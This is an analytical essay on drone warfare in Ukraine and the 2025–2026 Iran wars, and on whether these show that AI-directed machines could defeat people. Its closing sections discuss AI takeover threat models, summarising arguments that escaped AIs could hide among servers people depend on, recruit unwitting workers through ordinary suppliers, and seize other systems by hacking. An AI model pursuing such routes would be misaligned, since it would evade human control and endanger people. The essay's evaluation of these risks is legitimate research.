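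The total labour is still large. At the rate of 10 million drones a year that Zelensky announced in July, each hour of hand work per drone adds 10 million hours a year, or about 5,000 full-time workers. Testing, repairs, and making warheads and parts require more. The 50,000 ground robots are heavier and more complicated than the drones, and their makers draw on the same supply of engineers.

Molloy found that Ukraine also depends on China for key parts. Most of the world's drone batteries are Chinese. China has restricted exports of drones and some drone parts in stages since 2023, and since April 2025 it has required export licences for certain rare-earth magnets.

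The clearest example of the effect of a sudden cut-off is Skydio, an American company that had supplied reconnaissance drones to Ukraine and bought its batteries from a Chinese supplier. After China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for other suppliers. Ukraine has so far avoided such a stop, and its drone output nearly doubled in 2025 despite the restrictions. But shortages can still raise costs quickly, as they did when the price of fibre-optic cable jumped in 2026.

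Replacing the Chinese parts would take time. Ten million drones a year, with four motors each, need 40 million motors, and nearly all of them contain magnets. Ukrainian companies have begun to make some motors and other components, but a company that builds motors with Chinese magnets still depends on China. Ukraine could store enough parts for a few months of fighting. To go on longer without Chinese suppliers, it would have to build factories and find workers for them.

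## What military exercises and other wars show

Some air-power specialists think the front in Ukraine is static because neither side has air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky to operate its own aircraft while the enemy cannot. Lieutenant General Landrum, an airman interviewed for CSIS's *Air and Space Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine*, said this made the war positional and attritional. In *Drones haven't won the fight in Ukraine*, Baker quotes Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, who called the drone war a symptom of the lack of air superiority. If they are right, drones fill a gap that a modern air force would not leave, and the kill zone may not appear in other wars.

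### The case for crewed aircraft

Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher, made this argument most fully in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* in August 2025. An aircraft that can get close to its targets can destroy armoured vehicles, fighting positions, command posts and factories with guided bombs that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each. One jet carries several of these bombs per flight, and existing factories can make the bombs in large numbers.

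An FPV drone is cheaper than a bomb for destroying a truck near the front. At Jajcay's $500 a flight and OSW's failure rate of 60 to 80%, destroying a target takes $1,250 to $2,500 worth of drones on average. But an FPV drone can't bring down a warehouse or reach a headquarters 200 kilometres away. The price of the bomb also leaves out the jet, its crew and its base.

Bronk also argued that drones are effective partly because of other weapons. Minefields slow Russian troops, and artillery, rockets and glide bombs force them to spread out, so they are moving slowly in small groups when drones attack. An army that bought drones instead of these weapons would probably get fewer kills from each drone than Ukraine does. He pointed out that Ukraine inflicted its most devastating defeats on Russia in the first two years, with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry.

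Part of his case is now out of date. He wrote that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite its skill with drones, but the Russian advance stopped in 2026. However, Operation Vivaldi, which followed months of strikes by piloted aircraft, fits his view that drones work best in support of other forces.

Bronk thinks NATO could get its aircraft over a Russian army, but only with urgent investment. His plan would use drones as cheap decoys and jammers to fill Russian radar screens and draw fire from air-defence crews, so that expensive missiles could reach the launchers. Nobody has tried this against Russia with a large Western air force.

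### Hedgehog 2025 and simulated kills

Drones can look much stronger in an exercise than in combat. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, a small Ukrainian drone team reportedly "destroyed" much of a larger NATO force. The kills were simulated, so their value as evidence depends on how the umpires scored a hit and on whether the NATO units could jam or shoot down the drones.

Figures from Jajcay's team give an idea of the possible error. The team's combat hit rate was 43%, but excluding flights lost to enemy jamming and counting hits with failed warheads raises it to 77%. An exercise that had no jamming and counted every drone that reached its target as a kill would therefore make the same crew look almost twice as effective. The true gap could be wider, because many drones that explode still fail to destroy an armoured vehicle.

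Exercises can also understate drones. Simulated attacks don't make soldiers afraid to leave cover, and safety rules may keep aircraft away from troops.

Preparation affects exercise results as much as scoring does. According to Bronk, Russian vehicles and positions now have netting, bar armour and short-range jammers almost everywhere, and even briefly trained Russian infantry learn how to shoot at drones. A NATO battalion without this equipment and training will probably do badly when it first meets experienced Ukrainian crews in an exercise. The result would show how vulnerable the battalion is now, but would be a poor guide to how it would perform after six months of war. Its current vulnerability still matters, because an army can lose a lot of ground before it adapts.

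Western armies are aware of the problem. Major Rachel Martin, who directs the US Army's drone lethality course, told Baker that the Army needed to catch up. She also teaches her students that a drone is sometimes the wrong weapon for the mission.

### Israel and the United States against Iran

The wars with Iran are a closer test of the air-superiority argument, because one side controlled most of the sky and the other relied on missiles and cheap drones. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days. According to Bronk, Israeli special forces used small drones and loitering munitions to help open the way for crewed jets and large armed drones, which delivered most of the firepower. Iran replied with ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones. Fewer than 50 of the missiles hit bases, populated areas or critical infrastructure, according to Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, an American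 think tank.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Israel more than 750, according to Park's CSIS analysis, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Americans began with Tomahawk and other long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. After breaking enough of Iran's air defences to fly over much of the country, they switched mainly to guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each.

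By the ceasefire of 7 April, the United States had struck 13,000 targets and destroyed about 80% of Iran's air-defence systems, according to its top general, Dan Caine. His figures appear in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a report from JINSA, a Washington think tank that focuses on American and Israeli security. Israel reported hitting about 4,000 targets over the same weeks. That is hard to reconcile with Park, who thought Israel accounted for more than half of the 15,000 targets hit by day 14, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of a target.

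The Americans lost few service members while attacking Iran from the air. Thirteen had died by 10 April, none of them over Iran. Six were killed when a tanker aircraft crashed in Iraq, six by a single Iranian drone attack on a port in Kuwait, and one at a base in Saudi Arabia. Iran shot down an F-15E fighter on 3 April, and the Americans lost more aircraft while rescuing its crew, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

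Crewed aircraft can therefore still do enormous damage to a country with weak air defences. The campaign doesn't show that they would break a front like Ukraine's, because no American or Israeli army tried to advance into Iran.

The fighting in southern Lebanon, where Israeli troops fought the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah with their own air force overhead, offers a small comparison with the ground war in Ukraine. On 8 April about 50 Israeli jets hit around 100 targets in ten minutes, but Hezbollah still fired about 70 rockets into Israel the next day. By 10 April, twelve Israeli soldiers had died in the fighting in Lebanon, and Israel claimed to have killed more than 1,400 Hezbollah fighters. These losses are much smaller than those in the Donbas, but Hezbollah is also far smaller than either army there.

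### How many Iranian drones got through

Estimates of Iran's launches in 2026 differ by several hundred. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)* counts about 4,400 one-way attack drones from Iran and its allies before the ceasefire. Cicurel and colleagues count about 5,156 up to 10 April. Only about 170 missiles and drones were launched in the extra days they cover, so most of the difference must come from how the launches were counted. The July figure in the table comes from another JINSA report, Gabber's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

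| Attacker and period | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | Over 1,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Iran and its allies, 28 February – 7 April 2026 | About 4,400 | About 90% | About 440 |
| Russia against Ukraine, nearly the same weeks | Over 10,000 | About 90% | About 1,000 |
| Iran, 7–27 July 2026 | At least 366, including missiles | No figure | No figure |

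Park found that the Gulf states' own reports imply interception rates of 80 to 90%, but outsiders have not verified these figures. At 80%, twice as many drones would have got through as at 90%.

Iran used fewer drones than Russia but did more economic damage. Many of its most valuable targets, including oil terminals, gas plants and ports that supply much of the world, were only 100 to 300 kilometres from the launch sites. According to Washington Institute figures, the drones and missiles together cut Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports by 17%. Saudi Arabia said attacks on its energy facilities had cut its oil production capacity by about 600,000 barrels a day, more than Reuters estimated Russia lost to Ukrainian strikes in April.

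Iran also kept the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, mostly closed. Only nine ships passed through in the first day and a half of the ceasefire, compared with about 140 a day before the war. Drones were only part of the reason, since mines and the threat of missiles also kept ships away.

### The price of interception

In the Iran war, the United States and its partners stopped most of the drones and missiles, but at a cost they could not sustain. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* estimates that they used 11,294 munitions worth about $26 billion in those 16 days, including at least $19 billion of missile interceptors. Half a million rounds from automatic guns cost about $25 million, or roughly $50 each.

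Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, according to Park. RUSI puts the later average at 94 drones and 33 missiles a day, which makes about 3,100 drones and 900 missiles by day 16. As a rough average, the interceptors cost almost $5 million for each weapon Iran launched. A Shahed costs about $35,000, so all the drones Iran launched before the ceasefire would have cost about $150 million.

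This comparison makes the drones look too effective, because much of the $19 billion was spent on stopping ballistic missiles, which cheap weapons can't do. Sources disagree about how much was spent on stopping drones. Park writes that the defenders generally used aircraft, helicopters and short-range weapons against them rather than Patriot missiles. RUSI mentions eight Patriots fired at one drone. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Boot writes that it quickly became clear that using $3.4 million Patriots against drones was not cost-effective, which suggests that it happened often enough to matter. Eight Patriots cost about $27 million, nearly 800 times the price of the Shahed.

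Part of this bill was avoidable. Six of Ukraine's Sting interceptors for each of the 4,400 drones would have cost about $61 million, not counting crews and radars. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that neither the Gulf states nor the American forces in the region appeared to have copied Ukraine's low-cost defences, although Russia had been launching Shaheds for years. The Gulf states signed agreements with Kyiv for this equipment and expertise only after the war had started. They would still have less room than Ukraine to place defences along a drone's route, because a drone that flies 150 kilometres over water passes few places where a team could wait for it.

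The drone attacks in the Gulf therefore resembled an exercise against unprepared units, but with live warheads. The defence was expensive partly because of the drones and partly because the defenders had not bought the right weapons in time.

The interceptor shortage outlasted the first phase of the war. A June agreement between Washington and Tehran broke down on 8 July, and Iran attacked at least nine American outposts in the region that month, according to Turse (2026) in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*. An American official told Turse that interceptor stocks were so low that US forces were letting some missiles and drones through when they judged no American lives were at risk. Iran launched about 17 missiles and drones a day in those weeks, a small fraction of the rate in March. Three American soldiers died in attacks on a base in Jordan. Turse cites a CSIS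 estimate that rebuilding the stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors would take at least three years.

### What bombing did not stop

Air superiority reduced Iran's launches. Iran sent about 500 drones a day in the first four days of the war and 20 to 50 a day by early April. Bombing of launchers, storage sites and factories explains much of the drop, although Park notes that Iran may also have been saving its remaining drones. Ukraine has never been able to reduce Russia's Shahed launches this much, because it can't fly aircraft freely over Russia.

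The remaining launches were very hard to eliminate. Caine said American forces and their partners had struck every Shahed factory, yet the Washington Institute counted around 137 drone strikes on the day of the ceasefire. Crews had dispersed and hidden drones in tunnels, woods and industrial buildings. Estimates of the damage varied widely. At the end of March, the American command for the region claimed to have damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's drone production, while news reports said US intelligence could confirm the loss of only about a third of its drone capability. The military's later estimate was as high as 85%.

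Iran also attacked the bases that make air superiority possible. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports hits on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries. RUSI counts at least a dozen damaged radars and satellite terminals, and notes that without radar coverage defenders need more interceptors for each target. A modern air force that is almost safe in the air is therefore still exposed to cheap drones on the ground, as Russia's bombers were during Operation Spiderweb.

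Boot notes that the campaign neither toppled the Iranian government nor secured its enriched uranium. He concludes that the United States should buy fewer tanks, crewed fighters and surface ships and many more drones. Bronk had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Israel's campaign a year earlier. They differ partly because Bronk asks how to destroy an invading army, while Boot asks how to afford a long war.

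Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, goes further than Boot. He argues that the United States lost a war it should have won because it had no large force of AI-enabled drones. He thinks that with tens of thousands a day, it could have found and destroyed many more launchers and possibly kept the strait open. Park gives this some support, reporting that bombing slowed partly because finding and checking new targets takes time. More cameras over Iran would have helped with both tasks. But the drones that Ukraine uses in such numbers fly tens of kilometres, and Iran is very large, with launch sites spread across it. Drones with the necessary range cost much more, so Ukraine's production figures don't show that Ferguson's force is affordable.

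### Which findings travel

Militaries can use cheap precision weapons at scale without the conditions found in Ukraine. Iran damaged airports, refineries and radars with $35,000 drones while under heavy bombardment. American guided bombs are also cheap and precise, and a crewed jet supplies their range. Methods also spread quickly between wars. Fox News reports that Iran has deployed fibre-optic and jet-powered drones after studying the war in Ukraine. Defence has been expensive in other wars too, though defenders who prepare can lower the cost considerably.

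Vehicles are probably exposed in other wars too, but the Iran wars provide little evidence because they involved no armoured advances. The best evidence that this exposure does not depend on the current kill zone comes from early in the war in Ukraine, before FPV drones were common. In May 2022 a Russian column tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river. An essay for the Australian Army Research Centre cites an estimate that 485 of the 550 soldiers were killed or wounded, and puts the losses at more than 80 vehicles. A Ukrainian engineer said he had used a basic commercial drone to check the crossing points for the artillery. If his account is right, a column is in danger wherever an enemy has a cheap camera overhead and any accurate weapon within reach. An air force could reduce that danger by destroying the artillery, but fighter jets are poorly suited to shooting down every small drone.

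The static front is the finding most likely to depend on local conditions. In Ukraine, both sides have similar numbers of drones, both are short of willing infantry, and ground-based air defences keep both air forces at a distance. Iran lost about 80% of its air defence systems in less than six weeks to two of the world's strongest air forces. Russia's defences are much stronger and have had more than four years of practice, though against a far smaller air force. Bronk's argument depends on whether NATO aircraft could break them quickly, before the front became static, and neither war with Iran shows whether they could.

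## The argument from Ukraine to a war between people and AI-directed machines

Cheap drones, most of them flown by hand, already cause most of the Russian casualties in Ukraine. They would do more damage if pilots were easier to find, jamming did not cut their links, and human staffs could choose targets faster. An AI with the abilities of a skilled person could fly every drone, keep them operating when links failed, and coordinate the whole force at once. If hand-flown drones can stop an army, machines directed by such an AI should be able to defeat one.

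That is the strongest form of the argument from Ukraine to a war between people and AI. Popular versions leave out the middle steps. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, goes straight from the drones' share of casualties to the fear that people will lose control. War Room (2025) cites the same share alongside a warning from Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, that AI-driven warfare could become an uncontrollable arms race.

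### Who holds which position

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on Ukraine. He published it in 2022, before small drones dominated the front. It requires fairly little of robots, which at first would only have to guard what he called an "AI headquarters", where AIs could safely run servers and factories. He thought guarding it could be straightforward if people had already put AI in charge of many drones.

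Other writers worry about the people who control AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems could seize power with very few human supporters. Severini makes a similar argument from Ukraine's robots in *War by Other Means* (2026). He argues that citizens limit what a government can do with its army because they can dodge the draft, desert or mutiny, and that robots do none of these things. He expects power to move from citizens to the firms that make the machines. He also treats as confirmed the unproven report that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine.

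Two more speculative pieces describe where drone warfare might end up. In *Drone Wars Endgame*, an online forum post, every unit flies, chooses its own targets and communicates by a narrow beam such as a laser, so jamming has little effect. *Automating the Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on military robotics, opens with a lone soldier who orders a robot army to attack, then goes back to sleep. Its author expects one pilot to manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred, but acknowledges that people still fully control most combat robots in Ukraine.

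### Better command with the same machines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the biggest change will come in command and control. Command and control is how a military gathers information, makes decisions and coordinates its units. Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He pointed out that most drones in Ukraine don't cooperate with each other. Ten thousand drones that each hunted alone would be a much weaker force than ten thousand that attacked from several directions at once and repaired their own communications network.

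Armies divide into battalions, companies and squads because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Scharre compared this with team sports, which rarely field more than about a dozen players a side. A football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different kind of organisation, and he thinks software could provide it.

In Sur, Sempere and colleagues' *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Scharre gave a group of forecasters examples from games and war. The chess program AlphaZero starts with the same pieces as its opponent and sees the same board, but it attacks across the whole board more effectively than people do. Players of the computer games StarCraft and Dota 2 have said that AI opponents never gave them a moment's rest. During the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, bombing had destroyed Iraqi headquarters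 and radio links, so by the time Iraqi commanders reacted to a report, the Americans had already moved on.

These examples show that better decisions can win with equal pieces, but they are weak evidence about war. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games under fixed rules, and nobody can practise a war against humanity that way. The American forces in 2003 also had far better weapons than the Iraqis, so speed was only part of the reason they won.

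A simple model shows how many extra machines better command might offset. In *Ukraine's Drone War* (2026), Kasapoğlu discusses Lanchester's laws, formulas from 1916 for how two forces wear each other down. In the best-known version, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at it. If one side has A machines of effectiveness a, and the other has B machines of effectiveness b, they are evenly matched when a × A² = b × B². If AI command doubled each machine's effectiveness, the other side would need about 1.4 times as many machines to stay level, and if it quadrupled effectiveness, the other side would need twice as many.

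In the model, greater numbers can therefore make up for worse command, but the model assumes that every unit can reach every enemy. That assumption fits a swarm in open country better than it fits soldiers hiding in cellars. The model also suggests that hundreds of millions of AI copies would add little firepower unless they had machines to direct.

### The sceptics' case

Scharre expects AI to transform war, but he doubts that an AI could simply take over by force. He told 80,000 Hours that he would want to know the specific mechanism. He thinks a takeover would probably require armed forces much more automated than today's, and he expected militaries to keep people involved for sensible reasons. He worries more about AI taking control of corporations or of the information people rely on. On coups, he agreed that automation helps a ruler whose troops might refuse to fire on protesters, but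 he questioned how large the effect would be.

A second objection is that AI systems tend to fail badly in conditions they were not trained for, and a wartime enemy deliberately creates such conditions. Scharre gives the example of a drone that sees a man in a dark alley. Software can learn to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps better than people can, but judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

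Some of the people who build and use Ukraine's drones are just as cautious. Andriy Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering makes drone guidance systems, told the Kyiv Independent that the company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving cars without making a product that people could be sure of. Kasapoğlu writes that unmanned systems "do not replace soldiers" in Ukraine, and that the country's wall of drones is also a sign of weakness, because it makes up for shortages of artillery, armour, aircraft and people.

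Adoption takes time as well. British forces led in developing aircraft carriers between the world wars but fell behind Japan and the United States because of bureaucratic disputes. The US Air Force still has its Reaper drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. The US Army, which gives pilots less importance, automated take-off and landing earlier on much the same aircraft.

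Scharre's last objection is that AI won't make aircraft or missiles much faster, because propulsion improves slowly. He expects an exchange of missiles to take hours, and a ground invasion to take at least days and more likely a couple of weeks. But attacks on computer networks could unfold in minutes.

Most of these objections concern today's software or the habits of armies. They are weaker against Karnofsky, who assumes an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Such an AI would presumably judge the man in the alley about as well as a human pilot does. The physical objection applies to any AI, however capable, because it would still need machines, fuel and factories.

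The six steps below therefore assume that the AI has human-level ability and test the rest of the argument against the war in Ukraine. Conclusions without a named author are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, not published findings.

### Casualty shares and victories

The war in Ukraine offers no direct evidence on whether machines beat people, because both armies consist of people with machines. The share of casualties that drones cause shows which weapon caused the losses, but not who is winning. If two equal armies each lose 1,000 soldiers a day, 750 of them to drones, then drones cause 75% of the casualties on both sides and neither army gains on the other.

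Scharre makes a similar point with the Gatling gun. Its inventor hoped that automating fire would reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield. But its successor, the machine gun, helped to kill huge numbers of men in the First World War, and armies still needed millions more to hold the trenches.

A fair test would set machines alone against people who also had machines. In the nearest case, Russian troops with drones reportedly defeated the attack by 28 ground robots near Lyman. Ukrainian operators were probably steering those robots, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI would have used them.

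The war in Ukraine provides better evidence about what happens to soldiers who lose their drones. In 2025 Russia advanced where it had first driven off the Ukrainian drone crews, so an army without working drones would probably lose ground to a machine force. This supports the claim that people would need machines of their own in a war against AI-directed machines, but it does not show whether people who had such machines would lose.

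### What removing the pilots would gain

Scharre gave the same figure as Azhnyuk, the developer who hopes to multiply Ukraine's FPV force by 100. Scharre said each drone now needs a pilot, while one person could launch an autonomous swarm of 100. Both men are counting drones per person, and neither cites a measurement of how much more damage those drones would do.

Production figures suggest that the gain in a long war would be far smaller. Ukraine was using roughly 21,600 drones a day in October 2026, by the estimate in the section on production records. Its claimed output of 10 million a year comes to about 27,400 a day, so even with unlimited free pilots it could launch only about a quarter more drones. A hundredfold increase would take 2.2 million drones a day, about 80 times its claimed output.

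Software could also raise the share of drones that hit something. The same estimate assumed 38 hits for every 100 drones, so even if every drone hit, there would be 2.6 times as many hits. The two gains together would multiply hits by about 3.3. Casualties would probably grow less, because in 2026 Ukraine's strikes rose much faster than the Russian casualties it recorded.

These are averages over months, and they rest on Ukrainian claims. Removing pilots would matter much more in a sudden attack. Launching 10 million stockpiled drones within a week would mean flying about 1.4 million a day. At ten flights a day per pilot, that would take more than 140,000 pilots, which no army could train for one week's work. People or machines would still have to unpack, arm and launch the drones.

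A commentary in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) applied the same reasoning to Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian air bases. It said that each of the 117 drones had a skilled operator and that Russian defences, mainly jamming, stopped about half of them. It also said that Ukraine could have used a thousand drones had they been autonomous. Autonomy might well have saved most of the drones lost to jamming, which would have nearly doubled the number that arrived. But a thousand drones would have needed more than eight times as many hiding places on trucks, and hiding 117 had already taken 18 months of planning, so the supply of pilots was probably not the main limit on the size of the raid.

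AI-directed drones might still need a communications link. The most capable models don't fit on a small drone, so an AI running in a data centre would need a connection to its fleet, which people could jam as they jam pilots' links today. The AI could give each drone an order before launch and let simpler software carry it out, but the drones would then lose the close coordination that Scharre describes. It could also put larger computers near the front, but they would need power and protection there. The laser links in *Drone Wars Endgame* are hard to jam but need a clear line of sight, which trees, hills and fog often block.

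Both armies in Ukraine struggle to find enough drone operators, which supports the claim that AI would remove a real constraint. But the fighting there is evidence against a hundredfold gain in any long war. No one has tested how well AI could coordinate thousands of drones in combat.

### Holding ground and retaking it

Analysts dispute how far drones favour the defender, but drones have made it very dangerous to cross open ground on the front in Ukraine. In a war with AI, this would help people defend their cities, but those trying to recapture a data centre or factory from an AI would face the same difficulty as Ukraine's infantry.

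Writers on AI forums have debated a similar question about NATO. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* claims that modern tanks are dangerously outdated and that the alliance has few drones and little experience with them. The main counterargument is that drones make territory harder to seize, which helps an alliance meant to defend its own. This would also help an AI in Karnofsky's scenario, because at first it would only have to keep people out of its headquarters.

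But people could destroy such a site or cut off its electricity without capturing it, and the servers would stop working. In the war with Iran, American and Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Iran's air defences within six weeks, so a ring of cheap drones around a site would offer little protection from a modern air force. People could also besiege the site. Russia's method in 2025 was to attack the roads behind a sector for months before its infantry moved in, and a site that depended on deliveries of parts or fuel would be vulnerable to the same method.

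Karnofsky expected the AIs to avoid this by hiding. They might spread out over many sites, go underground, or run on the servers of a company that believed they were doing ordinary work. The Iranian crews who kept launching drones after weeks of bombing show that dispersal can work. But a drone crew is much easier to hide than a large data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity and needs cooling. If the AIs were hidden among servers that people depended on, the obstacle to destroying the servers would be the harm to those people, and the war in Ukraine provides no evidence on that.

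The defender's advantage could also be smaller against machines, because part of it comes from soldiers' unwillingness to die in an attack. Scharre described an argument by the military scholar Kenneth Payne that defenders often fight harder because they are protecting their homes, and that AI might cancel this advantage, though Scharre was not sure he accepted it. Ukraine does show how much morale can matter, since Scharre and many other analysts had expected Russia's material superiority to win the war quickly.

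Holding ground doesn't protect the people who live on it. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukrainians told visiting researchers that Russian crews trained their drone pilots by hunting civilians in Kherson, a city Ukraine holds. An AI that didn't want the city could still make it unlivable. The war in Ukraine therefore supports the claim that defenders have an advantage against an army that wants territory, but it is much less useful as evidence about an AI that wants something else.

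### Cheap weapons and the weaker side

Scharre thinks drones and AI help weaker forces more than strong ones, because a force can now get some air power without buying aircraft that cost $50 to $100 million each. His best example is Ukraine's unmanned boats full of explosives, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions.

Kasapoğlu reports that Russia had nearly eliminated Ukraine's navy by March 2022, and that Ukraine first attacked with unmanned boats that October. By 2026, Ukraine had destroyed or damaged about 30% of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The boats carried a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge, and people could build them in a garage or small workshop. Operators steered them all the way to the target. Kasapoğlu argues that human control was an advantage, because operators could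 adapt to a changing situation and Ukraine could attack sooner than if it had waited to develop a fully autonomous boat.

This suggests that people resisting a stronger machine force could do a lot of damage with simple, hand-steered weapons. But Ukraine had advantages that people in such a war might not have. Its companies could buy parts from China, its allies supplied money and weapons, and its boats used a satellite network that Russia could not destroy. Even during the blackouts of January 2026, its factories had enough power to keep building drones. An opponent that controlled the electricity grid or the satellites could cut off the factories' power or the boats' connection.

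People would also need time to build enough drones. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* reports that the British army had fewer than 450 FPV drones in August 2024, while a single Ukrainian factory was making 40,000 a month. That factory could have made the entire British stock in about eight hours. Ukraine's record suggests that a country with working industry can catch up in about a year, although most of Ukraine's early drones were simple and it was already at war.

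Cheap drones would also help the AIs. An AI that had just escaped human control would be the weaker side at first, with few machines and no army. The AIs Karnofsky describes could earn money and buy drones or parts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's commentary makes a similar point about terrorists. The war in Ukraine supports the claim that cheap drones help the weaker side, but which side would be weaker in a war with AIs depends on when the fighting starts and who owns the factories.

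### Workers, stocks and suppliers

An AI fleet of today's machines would need people to build, transport and repair it, as Ukraine's drone force does. Scharre also mentions limits on production, transport and maintenance, although he expects autonomy to favour much larger forces. Severini thinks machines may take over the fighting while people move back into maintenance, refinement and training.

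If those workers stopped, the fleet would have only the drones already in stock. At about 20 drones per casualty, the estimate in the section on production records, a stock of ten million would cause about 500,000 casualties. Ukraine claims that Russia lost more than 400,000 soldiers in 2025, and Russia kept attacking. The drones would do terrible damage, but a large country willing to keep fighting might survive it. The estimate is based on attacks on soldiers who had learned to hide and disperse, so the same number of drones would cause more casualties among unprepared troops or civilians.

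Workers might not stop, however. Karnofsky expected AIs to recruit people with money, threats, false claims or genuine promises, and to rent property through them. The drone parts trade shows how this could work. Chinese companies sell parts for the drones of an army whose aims they may not share, and a worker who makes motors has little reason to ask which drones will use them. An AI that bought parts through ordinary companies could rely on thousands of people who didn't know they were working for it.

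Crews to work near the fighting would be harder to recruit, because they would be in danger and would know what they were taking part in. An AI could use robots for some of this work, but today's robots need crews of their own.

The war in Ukraine is evidence against the idea that a machine force could fight for long without people today. It doesn't show that people would refuse to help such a force. It also provides no evidence about factories in which robots make robots, which would remove most of the need for people.

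### Taking over a fleet through its software

Either side may be able to stop the other's fleet or turn it around by breaking into its software. Karnofsky thought that AIs might infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Scharre expects cyber conflict to move beyond human control much sooner than fighting on land or in the air, because software operates natively in cyberspace.

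When SpaceX blocked Russian users of Starlink, it showed that whoever runs a service can switch it off. Severini adds that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in the waters off Crimea. During the Iran war, a dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon over the subscription for unmanned munitions ended with each drone costing twice as much. These cases concern an owner's control of its own network. No one has publicly reported that the Russian or Ukrainian army took over large numbers of enemy drones by hacking them. Such a takeover would be much closer to what Karnofsky describes.

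If every machine in a fleet ran the same software, one flaw could affect all of them. Ukraine's drones vary, which makes repairs harder but probably also means that an attacker couldn't disable most of the force with one method. An AI that updated its whole fleet at once would give its enemies a single system to attack, though people might struggle to exploit this if the AI was better than they were at finding flaws.

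People's own weapons depend on software too. According to Severini, the US military's Maven targeting system is difficult to change or replace without continued help from the companies that develop it. If the AIs on the other side had helped to write or run such a system, commanders would have to decide during the war whether to trust it. An FPV drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable is much less exposed because it needs no other network.

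To study how governments might respond to such an AI, RAND researchers ran a "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Despite its name, the exercise did not simulate a war with robots, and it tested what officials would recommend rather than whether their recommendations would work.

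Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic measures: specialised AI tools, a worldwide shutdown of the internet, and an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, which can damage electronics over a wide area. In principle, one country could take these measures quickly and alone. In Ukraine, drone crews, artillery and headquarters rely on satellite internet and shared software, so a pulse or an internet shutdown would also cripple much of the human side's drone force. A shutdown would probably do less to drones that carried all their software on board.

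The war in Ukraine shows that control of a network can decide whether drones fly, but it gives no evidence about whether people or AIs would be better at seizing each other's fleets.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts about this war have a mixed record, which is a reason for some caution in both accepting and dismissing claims about what AI will do to warfare. The table compares six forecasts with the situation in early December 2026.

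| Forecast | When it should come true | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia would defeat Ukraine (Scharre and many other analysts, 2022) | Within about 30 days | Wrong: the war is in its fifth year |
| Full automation adds little to AI-assisted pilots (sceptics in online debates, 2024) | No date | Mostly right so far |
| Drone armies become fully autonomous and every unit flies (*Drone Wars Endgame*) | No date | Not observed, and ground robots have spread |
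| AI could lead decisions on the battlefield (Zelensky) | As soon as 2027 | No sign of it in Ukraine |
| Pre-emptive strikes on conventional targets become "terrifyingly easy" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) | Within five years | Too early to judge |
| Isolated use of autonomous weapons, then small swarms, then battles too fast for people to manage (80,000 Hours, interview with Scharre, 2025) | 5–10, 15–20 and 30–40 years | The first stage may have begun |

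Sceptics in 2024 argued that software couldn't tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, that commanders sometimes want to pass up a valid target to wait for a better one, and that a mistake could kill friendly troops. Some also argued that for attacks far behind the front, Ukraine was short of suitable drones, not pilots. The first three reasons still hold, but the last is much weaker now that Ukraine makes millions of drones and its mid-range attacks have grown quickly, partly with AI guidance.

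The prediction has held mainly because terminal guidance made AI-assisted pilots so much better. In early 2025, CSIS described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration, while partial autonomy was already advancing. No one has fielded a fully autonomous force that could test the sceptics' view of the size of the gain, so they may have been right only because armies had not yet built one.

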